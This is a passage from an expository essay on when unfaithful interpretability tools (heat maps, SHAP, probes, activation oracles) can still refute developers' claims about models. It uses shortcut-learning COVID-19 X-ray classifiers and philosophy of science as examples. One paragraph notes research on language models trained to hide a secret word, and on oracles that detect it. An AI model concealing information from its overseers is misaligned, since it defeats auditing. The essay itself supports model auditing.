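# Using unfaithful interpretability tools to refute claims about AI models

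## The tools and what makes an explanation unfaithful

Interpretability is the study of how to explain machine-learning models in terms that people can follow. A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced a given output. Researchers have therefore built tools that return something easier to understand, such as a picture of the pixels that influenced the output or a sentence about the network's internal state. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the model produced its output. These tools often return unfaithful explanations, and a tool that does so cannot establish how a model works, but it may still be able to show that a claim about a model is false. This possibility matters to auditors, who often have to test a developer's assurance that a model does not use some piece of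 information.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, modeled on systems that other groups had recently published. The positive examples were 408 images that a public repository had collected from journal figures and websites. The negative examples came from one American hospital's archive of 112,120 images. The networks did well on unseen images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

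Do the pixels that show the lungs determine such a classifier's output, or do other pixels contribute as well? A network could score well here without using the lungs at all, because any systematic difference between the two collections separates the sick from the healthy. For instance, the letter that radiographers place on an image to mark left or right had a different style in each collection. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task is called a *shortcut*.

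### What each tool returns

An *attribution method* takes a model, one input and one output, and scores how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. For an X-ray, the features are pixels or patches of pixels. The simplest scores are gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains the rationale that an input matters if a small change to it makes a big change to the output. LIME hides random sections of the image, records the output each time and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP divides credit for the output among the features using a rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backwards through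 the network, splitting it among the units that contributed.

Several of these methods need a *baseline*, a reference input or set of inputs to compare with the input being explained. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 50 random radiographs as the baseline for SHAP. For LIME, it used 1,000 altered copies of each image, with the hidden sections set to zero. Other choices would generally have given different scores.

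A *saliency map*, or heat map, is a set of such scores drawn as a picture. DeGrave and colleagues' maps for the COVID-19 classifiers highlighted the lungs on some images. They also highlighted side markers, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A map's resolution affects what it highlights. Grad-CAM, a popular technique, scores coarse cells instead of pixels, and on one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks it divided the X-ray into a ten-by-ten grid. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions concentrated on the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, while finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

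An *attention map* shows weights computed inside a transformer, the network design behind language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into positions. The one that Chapagai and colleagues trained cut each X-ray into 400 patches and added one extra position that gathers information for the final decision. In every layer, several parallel units called heads each compute how heavily each position draws on the others, and an attention map is the table of those weights for one head in one layer. To answer the question about the lungs, an analyst would take the weights of the decision position and display them over the patches. But after the first layer, each position already holds information from elsewhere in the image, so a large weight on a lung patch does not necessarily mean a large weight on lung pixels. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to attention maps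 from older language models, in which a recurrent network mixed information from different words before the attention step.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a network's *activations*, the lists of numbers that the network computes at an internal layer. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations on many labelled images and trains the probe on them. The probe then gives a prediction for each image, and the researcher measures its accuracy on a test set. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive stages of a chest X-ray model and trained them to detect a collapsed lung. They then compared the probes' confidence on images with and without a chest drain, an obvious shortcut because doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed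 lung. Confidence on the positive cases rose from the thirteenth stage onwards, which they read as consistent with a localised shortcut such as a drain. However, the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images that they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one. For the COVID-19 classifiers, a researcher could train a probe to predict which hospital an image came from. High accuracy would show that the activations carry this information, but not whether the COVID-19 classifiers use it.

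*Activation-reading tools* turn activations into labels or text. The oldest still in use is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a code in which only a few of many entries are active at once. A person or another model then names each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this for medical-image models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* and found that as few as ten entries recovered up to 87.8% of performance on later tasks. For an X-ray classifier, the tool would return a short list of labels, perhaps including "chest drain" or "enlarged heart".

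Two newer tools answer in sentences, and so far researchers have used them mainly on language models. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a plain-language question, such as whether a film review is positive, and writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. A correct answer can still mislead about its source because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may rebuild the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone.

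A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the passage. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reward the pair for accurate rebuilding, which does not directly require the passage to be true. The passages tend to get the theme right but invent details. For example, if the input mentioned a dynasty, the passage might name a king the input never mentioned.

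### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning. They also bar human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

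Published work still treats a plausible explanation as evidence of how a model works. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applies seven attribution methods to a chest X-ray classifier, finds that they highlight the anatomy a radiologist would expect, and concludes that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy rather than dataset-specific confounders. But plausibility is a weak guide even to whether a prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.484 and 0.524 for their two networks at the hospital that supplied the training data, while the models' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. The measure did better for one network in Hanoi, at 0.618, but still scored below that network's confidence. These results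 don't show that the maps are unfaithful, because a confident false alarm also rests on strong apparent evidence of disease in the chest.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will pass a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation is useful because it is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information. A network can reach an output in more ways than there are explanations, so different processes must share the same explanation. On some inputs, the explanation therefore won't match the network's reasoning.

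The argument skips over the difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one. Losing information makes an explanation incomplete, but what remains can still be true. For example, "pixels in the right lung mattered" can be true of two networks that use those pixels in quite different ways. The statement becomes false when a reader takes it as the whole account, as people do when they conclude from a heat map that a classifier uses only the lungs. The argument also doesn't show how often the errors occur. It does show that a single counter-example is weak evidence against a tool, since a persistent critic will nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ across models, tasks and regions of inputs.

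Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. In the older of Chapagai and colleagues' two network designs, the hundred cells of the Grad-CAM map, before the method discards negative values, average to the final score minus a constant. The map is therefore an exact account of the network's last step. It is much less dependable for deciding whether the side marker played a part, because each cell in that last layer draws on a wide area of the original image. A bright cell over the lung may partly reflect pixels elsewhere.

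There is also no agreed way to measure how unfaithful an explanation is. Some tests randomise the model, some delete the high-scoring features, and others delete those features and retrain the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that the same method can pass some of these tests and fail others. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

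### What it would take to certify a mechanism

Suppose the developer of the classifier wants to certify how it reaches its answers. The developer must first identify the network's parts, but a list of the features it represents is not enough to explain the mechanism, because behaviour arises from how components interact across layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the circuit, the usual unit of explanation, as a map of those interactions.

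The developer must then intervene on the parts, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even a successful intervention shows only that a part matters, not what it does. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its singing at once, because the silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. After permanent damage to the same region, the song comes back. In a related effect in language models, later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

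An intervention also needs a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that inserting any foreign activation into a network may shift its output, whatever information the activation carries. DeGrave and colleagues used a control when they intervened on pixels. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction. The shift was larger than the one from swapping random patches of the same size. This is a *counterfactual test*, in which researchers change one thing, run the model again and measure the change in output. It showed that the markers influenced the output, but not how the model computed the output from them.

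The hardest requirement is to exclude rival accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and there were several ways to interpret what the units in a single circuit computed. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly under intervention. Nobody can search a large model this exhaustively, and there is little reason to expect fewer rival accounts there, so a developer who finds one account that fits has not shown that it is the only one.

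### Four claims an auditor may want to test

Most audit questions are narrower than "how does it work?". They concern a single feature, X, and come in four forms.

| Claim | Example for the COVID-19 classifier | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on X | The output depends on the lungs | No change to the lungs alone ever moves the output |
| The model does not rely on X | The output does not depend on the side marker | Some change to the marker alone moves the output |
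| The model encodes X | The activations carry the patient's sex | No method can recover sex from the activations |
| The model does not encode X | The activations carry no trace of the hospital | Some method recovers the hospital from them |

The assurance that a classifier "reads only the lungs" is a whole bundle of non-reliance claims, one for every feature outside the lungs.

Real models can encode information without relying on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain that a probe learns its own weights for the features that a network's last layer receives, so it may use information that the network ignores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both encoding and use in six models. Probes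 recovered the patient's sex with a score of 0.942, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Yet when the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that tracked sex linearly and retrained the disease classifier on what remained, its score fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's score by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 attributes they tried. The result covers linear use only, since a more flexible probe could still recover sex after the subtraction, with a score of 0.97.

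Some attribution methods produce much the same picture for a network with random weights as for a trained one, so a bright patch over the side marker may not be evidence against the claim that the classifier ignores the marker. The question is which of the four claims we can still refute with a tool that is so often wrong.

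## When an unreliable instrument can refute a claim

The hope that a poor tool can still refute a claim comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, describes testing as deduction. A scientist derives a prediction from a theory and compares it with what happens. If the prediction fails, the theory is refuted. Otherwise the theory survives for now, though a later test may still overturn it. This is because scientific laws are universal statements. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying.

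A developer's claim that a COVID-19 classifier ignores the side marker is universal, like a scientific law, because it covers every X-ray and every change to the marker. A thousand images on which the marker made no difference would not prove it, but DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was enough to refute it for their own networks.

### Finding one case and ruling out every case

An unfaithful tool that can refute a claim can also confirm one, because refuting a claim confirms its negation. For example, refuting "the model does not rely on the marker" confirms that the model relies on the marker. So it is wrong to say, without qualification, that unfaithful tools can refute but not confirm.

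One change to the marker that moves the output is enough to show that the model relies on the marker, and one method that recovers the patient's sex from the activations is enough to show that they encode it. Denying either claim means saying that no such change or method exists, so one success refutes the denial, but no finite number of failures establishes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

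A developer's claim that a classifier uses the lungs is fairly hard to refute, because an auditor would have to show that no change to the lungs ever matters, and fifty heat maps with dark lungs would not show that. A single counterexample anywhere else in the image can refute the claim that the classifier uses *only* the lungs.

Taken strictly, though, such a claim is almost certainly false, because changing the pixels of a side marker will nearly always change a network's output slightly. The developer therefore has to state which changes the claim covers and the largest effect it allows. For example, the claim might be that no swap of markers changes the odds of COVID-19 by more than 10%. If the claim covers few changes, an auditor can sometimes test them all. A hospital that uses four markers can try each one on every image in its test set, which settles whether the claim holds for those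 images and markers.

Swapping a marker and running the model again produces an actual counterexample, whereas a bright patch over the marker in a heat map is only evidence that some change to the marker would change the output. Concluding that it would depends on an assumption about the tool.

### Is the claim false, or the reading?

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation, because the physicist also relies on other theories to derive the prediction and to read the instruments. One of his examples is F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that polarised light vibrates in one particular direction. O. Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, two beams meeting at a certain angle should produce alternating light and dark bands. He looked for the bands with a photographic plate, found none and concluded that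 Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the plate recorded the light's intensity, and that intensity corresponded to the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with Wiener's result if intensity corresponds to potential energy instead.

A heat map raises the same difficulty. Suppose the developer says the classifier ignores the side marker, but the marker is bright on the auditor's map. To predict a dark marker from the developer's claim, we must also assume that the tool gives a feature a high score only if the model relies on it. The bright marker shows that at least one of the two, the claim or the assumption, is false, but not which.

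W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that we can test our statements about the world against experience only as a group, so anyone can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, if necessary by claiming to have hallucinated. Philosophers often combine the two arguments as the "Duhem-Quine thesis", although Gillies treats them as separate theses in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*. Duhem argued that a bad reading doesn't show where the error is. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, denies that this means a defender can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. A developer who dismisses every unwelcome map as an artefact needs Quine's stronger thesis.

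Popper accepted that conclusive disproof is impossible, since a critic can always call the results unreliable, as defenders of Newton did against Einstein. He therefore proposed a rule that empirical science should exclude such ways of evading refutation. The rule suits thermometers, because "the thermometer must be broken" is usually an excuse, but it suits attribution heat maps much less well. Some attribution methods barely distinguish a trained network from a randomised one, so a developer who blames the tool may well be right.

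Another approach is to weigh the two premises by how much one trusted each beforehand. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, by the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1997), examines an example from Jon Dorling. Astronomers had derived a value for the moon's acceleration from Newton's theory and the assumption that tidal friction was negligible, but the observed value was different. Dorling supposes that a scientist gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the tidal assumption 0.6, and thought the observed value fifty times more probable if the assumption was false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then lowers the probability of the assumption to 0.003 but that of Newton's theory only to 0.897.

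If we replace Newton's theory with the developer's claim, and the tidal assumption with the reliability of the heat map, a bright marker removes our trust in the heat map and barely changes our confidence in the claim. But Mayo points out that a scientist who started with the two degrees of belief swapped would reach the opposite conclusion. So although the calculation is sound, it can't settle a disagreement between a developer and a sceptical auditor, because each can choose starting beliefs that lead to the answer they prefer.

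Mayo proposes gathering evidence about the auxiliary assumption separately from the hypothesis under test. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose the patient as a whole, unlike a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. Mayo accepts the comparison with the doctor but argues that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms or estimating how probable each one is.

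Mayo (2018) gives an everyday example. Three scales each show that she has gained about four pounds during a trip abroad. To check them, she picks up three books that weigh a pound each, and every scale registers the extra three pounds. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the scales were right about the books and wrong only about her. Researchers can check a heat map in a similar way, by trying it on models with a known flaw and on models known to lack it.

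The comparison makes heat maps seem somewhat more reliable than they are. A scale measures the same quantity, weight, in both books and people. A method that correctly reports a model's reliance on a large printed letter might still go wrong on a faint texture or a feature spread across the whole image. A method tested on flaws that researchers planted in a model is therefore less certain to work on natural flaws than a scale tested on books is to work on a person.

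Separate testing also limits the excuses a developer can make. When someone blames an outside factor for an awkward result, Mayo suggests giving that factor every chance to produce the result. Suppose the developer says the method lights up any printed letter, whatever the model has learned. The auditor can test this by running the method on a randomised network with the same X-ray. If the letter stays dark, the developer needs a better explanation, but if it lights up, the auditor needs better evidence that the model relies on the letter.

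Laudan (1997) finds Mayo's treatment more sensible than the Bayesian one, but suspects that it solves a different problem from the one Duhem posed. Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, holds that nobody has a well-developed solution. Logically, they have a point, because testing can never rule out that the tool failed on this occasion. But an auditor doesn't need to rule that out, provided that the tool rarely flags models that lack the flaw.

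### Two ways of being wrong

A tool that tests models for a flaw can wrongly flag a model without the flaw or fail to flag a model with it. The tool's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a model that has the flaw. Its *specificity* is the probability that it doesn't flag a model that lacks the flaw, so its false-alarm rate is one minus its specificity.

Calling a tool unfaithful doesn't tell us which of these errors it makes. A method that leaves out most of what a model uses, but never highlights anything unused, is unfaithful even though its specificity is 1. Anything it highlights is something the model uses, but its failure to highlight something is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. A method that highlights everything the model uses, along with a good deal that it doesn't use, is also unfaithful. We can conclude that the model doesn't use whatever this method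 leaves out, but its highlights are not informative.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 classifiers, and 200 of them are flawed because they rely on the side marker. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, so it flags about 60 of the 200 flawed classifiers and about 16 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 76 flags, 60 are correct, so a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 79%. The tool does not flag the other 140 flawed classifiers or about 784 sound ones, so an unflagged classifier still has a 140 in 924, or 15%, probability of being flawed.

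The *likelihood ratio* of a reading expresses the same thing without the 20%. It is the number of times more probable the reading is if the flaw is present than if it is absent:

- for an alarm, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15
- for silence, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.71

To update a probability, the auditor converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An alarm raises the odds from 0.25 to 3.75, which is a probability of 79%. The table compares this tool with two others, starting from 20% each time.

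| Sensitivity | Specificity | Ratio for an alarm | Ratio for silence | Probability of a flaw after an alarm | Probability of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 15 | 0.71 | 79% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 26% | 2% |

The tool in the second row detects as many flawed models as the one in the first, but it also raises an alarm about a quarter of the sound ones. This makes it nearly useless for refuting claims, because an alarm raises the probability only from 20% to 23%. Even if the tool had a sensitivity of 1, its alarms would have a ratio of 4 and would raise the probability only to 50%.

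The third tool has the first tool's two error rates, swapped. Its alarms are nearly worthless, but when it raises no alarm, the probability of a flaw falls to 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound models, the first and third tools would each be right 64% of the time. An auditor could not tell from a single accuracy figure or faithfulness score which tool to use for refuting an assurance and which for offering one.

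The starting probability also matters. If only 1% of classifiers relied on the marker, an alarm from the first tool would raise the probability to 13%, because sound models would far outnumber flawed ones and set off most of the alarms. Mayo objects to giving hypotheses probabilities, except where their truth is the outcome of a random experiment. Drawing one classifier from a pool in which a fifth are flawed would qualify. An audit of one unusual model usually has no such pool, and the 20% is then somebody's judgement. The ratio of 15 does not depend on that judgement, so two people who start from different probabilities can still agree that the alarm should multiply their odds by 15.

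### Fifty looks at one model

So far the auditor has asked about one feature, chosen beforehand. But people often look over a whole heat map for anything suspicious. Mayo compares this kind of search to shooting at the side of a barn and then painting a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. She also gives the example of an investment fund that puts together several portfolios at random and sends its customers only the one that did best.

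Suppose an auditor divides the X-ray into 50 regions and the tool has a 2% false-alarm rate for each. If the errors are independent, a sound model has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of passing all 50, and so a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors in neighbouring regions may well occur together, which would lower the 64% figure. If false alarms always occurred in all 50 regions at once, it would be 2%.

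Now suppose the tool flags exactly one region. The probability of a flaw is 20% as before, and a flaw can affect only one region and is equally likely to be in any of them. The flagged region started at 0.4%, and its alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw there by 15. The other 49 regions were silent, which slightly lowers the odds of a flaw in each. The probability that the flaw lies in the flagged region is now 6%, but the probability that the model has a flaw anywhere is still 20%. The auditor has learned nothing about whether the model is flawed, because a sound model would produce one alarm on average.

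If the auditor had suspected the same bright region from the start, at 20%, and looked nowhere else, the map would have raised the probability to 79%. The likelihood ratio is 15 in both cases, so quoting it without the other 49 results can mislead. Mayo (2025) makes a related criticism of Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used as statistical tests. A Bayes factor depends only on how probable the data are under the two hypotheses, so it ignores choices that change the error rates, such as deciding when to stop collecting data after seeing the results. An auditor can avoid the problem in this example by including all 50 regions in the calculation instead of reporting only the one striking map.

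An auditor can compensate by demanding a stronger signal. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 2%, the rate for each region would have to fall to about 0.04%, and a threshold that strict would probably miss many real flaws. Alternatively, the auditor can treat the flagged region as a new hypothesis and run the tool again on fresh images. A second alarm there would raise the probability from 6% to 49% if the tool's errors in the two runs were independent. Often they aren't, because a method that tends to highlight printed letters by mistake will do so on the fresh images too. Mayo recalls a similar repeated error in medicine, where study after study found that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease because the women who took it were healthier to begin with. A large randomised trial then found that it raised the risk. Swapping the marker and measuring the model's output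 avoids repeating the tool's error, since the result doesn't depend on the heat map.

### Three conditions for a refutation

A reading from an unreliable tool can refute a claim if researchers used the claim to predict the reading in advance, know the tool's false-alarm rate, and would have gotten a different reading had the claim been true.

Without a prediction, people can reconcile almost any map with almost any claim. If the map highlights a chest drain, the developer can say that the model is examining the tissue around it. The claim "The model attends mainly to clinically relevant regions" then can't be refuted, like Popper's example of a forecast that it will rain or not rain tomorrow. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two interpretations can fit the same evidence. In an imaginary set of sentences for translation, every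 doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to the male doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", and these sentences can't show which. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for new sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, so a researcher has to state those predictions beforehand.

Lee and colleagues also rate whole families of tools for falsifiability. Attention fails, while probing and sparse autoencoders receive a "maybe". But falsifiability seems to be a property of claims rather than tools, since the same attention map can be used to illustrate a vague claim or test a precise one. For example, any attribution method could contradict the prediction that "on at least 95 of these 100 X-rays, the marker will score no higher than a random patch of the same size". Whether the contradiction would refute the developer's claim depends on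 the other two conditions.

An auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate on a fair number of models known to lack the flaw. Suppose the auditor tries the tool on 50 such models and it raises no alarm. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would produce that result one time in twenty. At a sensitivity of 0.30, an alarm from that tool would have a likelihood ratio of about 5 and would raise a 20% suspicion to 56%, instead of the 79% it would reach if the false-alarm rate were 2%. When false alarms are rare, a small error in estimating their rate can greatly change how much an alarm should raise suspicion.

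Even a well-measured rate is an average, and a particular reading may not be typical. Suppose one unused feature in fifty has sharp edges, as a printed side marker does, and a method flags all of these and no other unused features. Its false-alarm rate is 2% over all unused features but 100% for side markers. This is why the last condition concerns the particular reading. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, counts a test as severe only when a false conjecture would probably have failed it. If the auditor conjectures that the model relies on the marker, a reading in which the marker is bright tests this severely only if the marker would probably have stayed dark for a model that ignored it.

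Mayo describes an early check of this kind. A Dr Playfair had found a formula linking the specific gravities of elements to their atomic weights. The philosopher C. S. Peirce paired gravities with weights arbitrarily and found that the formula fitted about as often. A randomised network is the equivalent control for a heat map, but it is lenient because a network that has learned nothing differs from a trained classifier in many ways besides its use of the marker. A stricter control is a second classifier trained on the same X-rays, but with the markers shuffled among the patients so that they no longer predict the disease. The auditor can swap markers to confirm that this classifier ignores them, and then draw its heat map. If the marker is just as bright in that map, the original map is no evidence that the first classifier uses it.

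## Proofs about what attribution scores can rule out

A control classifier lets an auditor estimate how often a bright marker is a false alarm. For a few attribution methods, a proof can replace the estimate. Their formulas guarantee that a feature the model never uses scores exactly zero, so a nonzero score refutes the claim that the model never uses it. But people usually read a heat map as showing what mattered for one patient, and a nonzero score doesn't prove that the feature mattered for that patient.

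### Three formulas

Let f be the model, x the input to explain, xⱼ its jth feature, d the number of features and b the baseline. The scores for feature j are:

- gradient: ∂f/∂xⱼ, taken at x
- Integrated Gradients: (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt
- SHAP: the sum over S of w(S) × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!

The gradient is the slope of the output at x when only feature j changes. Integrated Gradients averages that slope along the straight line from the baseline to x, then multiplies the average by the feature's value in x minus its value in the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the method averages the results over the set.

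In the SHAP formula, S ranges over every group of features without j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. The weights w(S) add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of how much the output changes when feature j is added to S. With two features, the score for feature 2 is ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})].

A network can't run on part of an input, so the missing features need values. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes the two usual ways to choose them. *Interventional* SHAP takes them from randomly chosen other inputs, whether or not they fit with the features in S. *Conditional* SHAP uses only inputs that match x on the features in S. The interventional version is more common because it is much easier to sample.

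### What a nonzero score refutes

The *dummy property* requires a feature to score zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) attributes this axiom to Sundararajan and Najmi. An earlier paper on Integrated Gradients included the same requirement in an axiom called "sensitivity", which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.

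If feature j never changes the output, the slope in that direction is zero everywhere, so its gradient and Integrated Gradients scores are both zero. Interventional SHAP compares pairs of inputs that are identical except for feature j, so every difference it averages is also zero. An exactly computed nonzero score therefore disproves the claim "the model never uses this feature". Duhem's problem nearly disappears because the assumption about the tool is now a theorem, and the developer can only dispute whether the computer calculated the score correctly.

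The size of an interventional SHAP score can also refute claims about how small a feature's effect is. Suppose an auditor treats the side marker as a single feature and its score is 0.10 on the scale of predicted probability. The score is an average of differences in predicted probability when the marker is changed, so at least one of those differences must be 0.10 or more. This refutes the claim that every change to the marker moves the probability by less than 0.10.

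Integrated Gradients offers no such bound. The function f = 0.001 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. On the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the two features remain equal, so the slope is always 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂. The scores are therefore 1 and −1, hundreds of times larger than any change in output that either feature can cause. The function is contrived, but it shows that a large score from this method refutes only the strict claim that the feature has no effect at all, which is false for nearly every network anyway.

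The inputs that SHAP compares may also be unrealistic. Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the model computes f = x₁ − x₂, so its output on real data is always zero. If both features are 1 and their average is 0.5, their interventional scores are still 0.5 and −0.5. These scores correctly refute "the model never uses x₁", because the output changes if someone alters x₁ alone, but they don't refute "x₁ never affects the output on real data". For an X-ray, the comparisons involve composites of several patients' images, so a developer who restricts the claim to genuine X-rays can reject those composites as counterexamples.

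A nonzero score also doesn't show that the feature is a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods, including SHAP, LIME, LRP and Integrated Gradients, that give nonzero scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, in a chest X-ray, the brightness of the lungs might depend on both disease and exposure, while an empty corner shows the exposure alone. A good classifier could legitimately use the corner to correct for exposure. A nonzero score for the corner would still refute the claim that the classifier reads only the lungs.

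### When two features carry the same information

Conditional SHAP lacks the dummy property. Suppose the model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, which is again a copy of x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), no features available | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v({1}), only x₁ available | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}), only x₂ available | 0.5 | 1 |
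| v({1, 2}), both available | 1 | 1 |
| Score for x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score for x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ in the third row. If x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1 in every matching input, so the conditional version predicts an output of 1 from x₂ alone and gives the unused copy half the credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a more general example in which x₂ agrees with x₁ only with probability p. The conditional score for x₂ is then (p − 0.5) ÷ 2, so a feature that agrees 90% of the time still scores 0.2.

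This could easily mislead an auditor of the COVID-19 classifiers, because the side marker was only one of several features that differed between the two collections. The marker could have a substantial conditional score even if a classifier ignored it and relied on the image edges. The auditor might then reject the developer's claim even though it was true.

Defenders of conditional SHAP correctly point out that it breaks none of Shapley's original axioms. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains, those axioms concern the function v, not the model f. Researchers also disagree about what counts as using a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which some researchers want to credit a feature if it helps predict the features the model does use. Such credit could help someone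 looking for proxies. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, a conditional score for ethnicity might reveal that the two are linked.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, records opposite recommendations about which version of an attribution score to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional version for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Each version can suit some purpose, but only the interventional one can refute a claim that the model never uses a feature. An auditor therefore has to find out which version produced a score before drawing conclusions from it.

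Correlated features also limit what rankings can establish, because equally good models can rank two such features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a single ranking for all these models must then be wrong about some of them or leave the order of the two features open. In an audit, the claim "the model relies more on the lungs than on the marker" may therefore be true of one trained network and false after the developer retrains it on the same data.

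### Scores that are nonzero by chance

Computing exact SHAP scores requires v(S) for every group of features. Twenty features form about a million groups, and the 400 patches of an X-ray form more than 10¹²⁰, so software estimates the scores from a random sample of groups.

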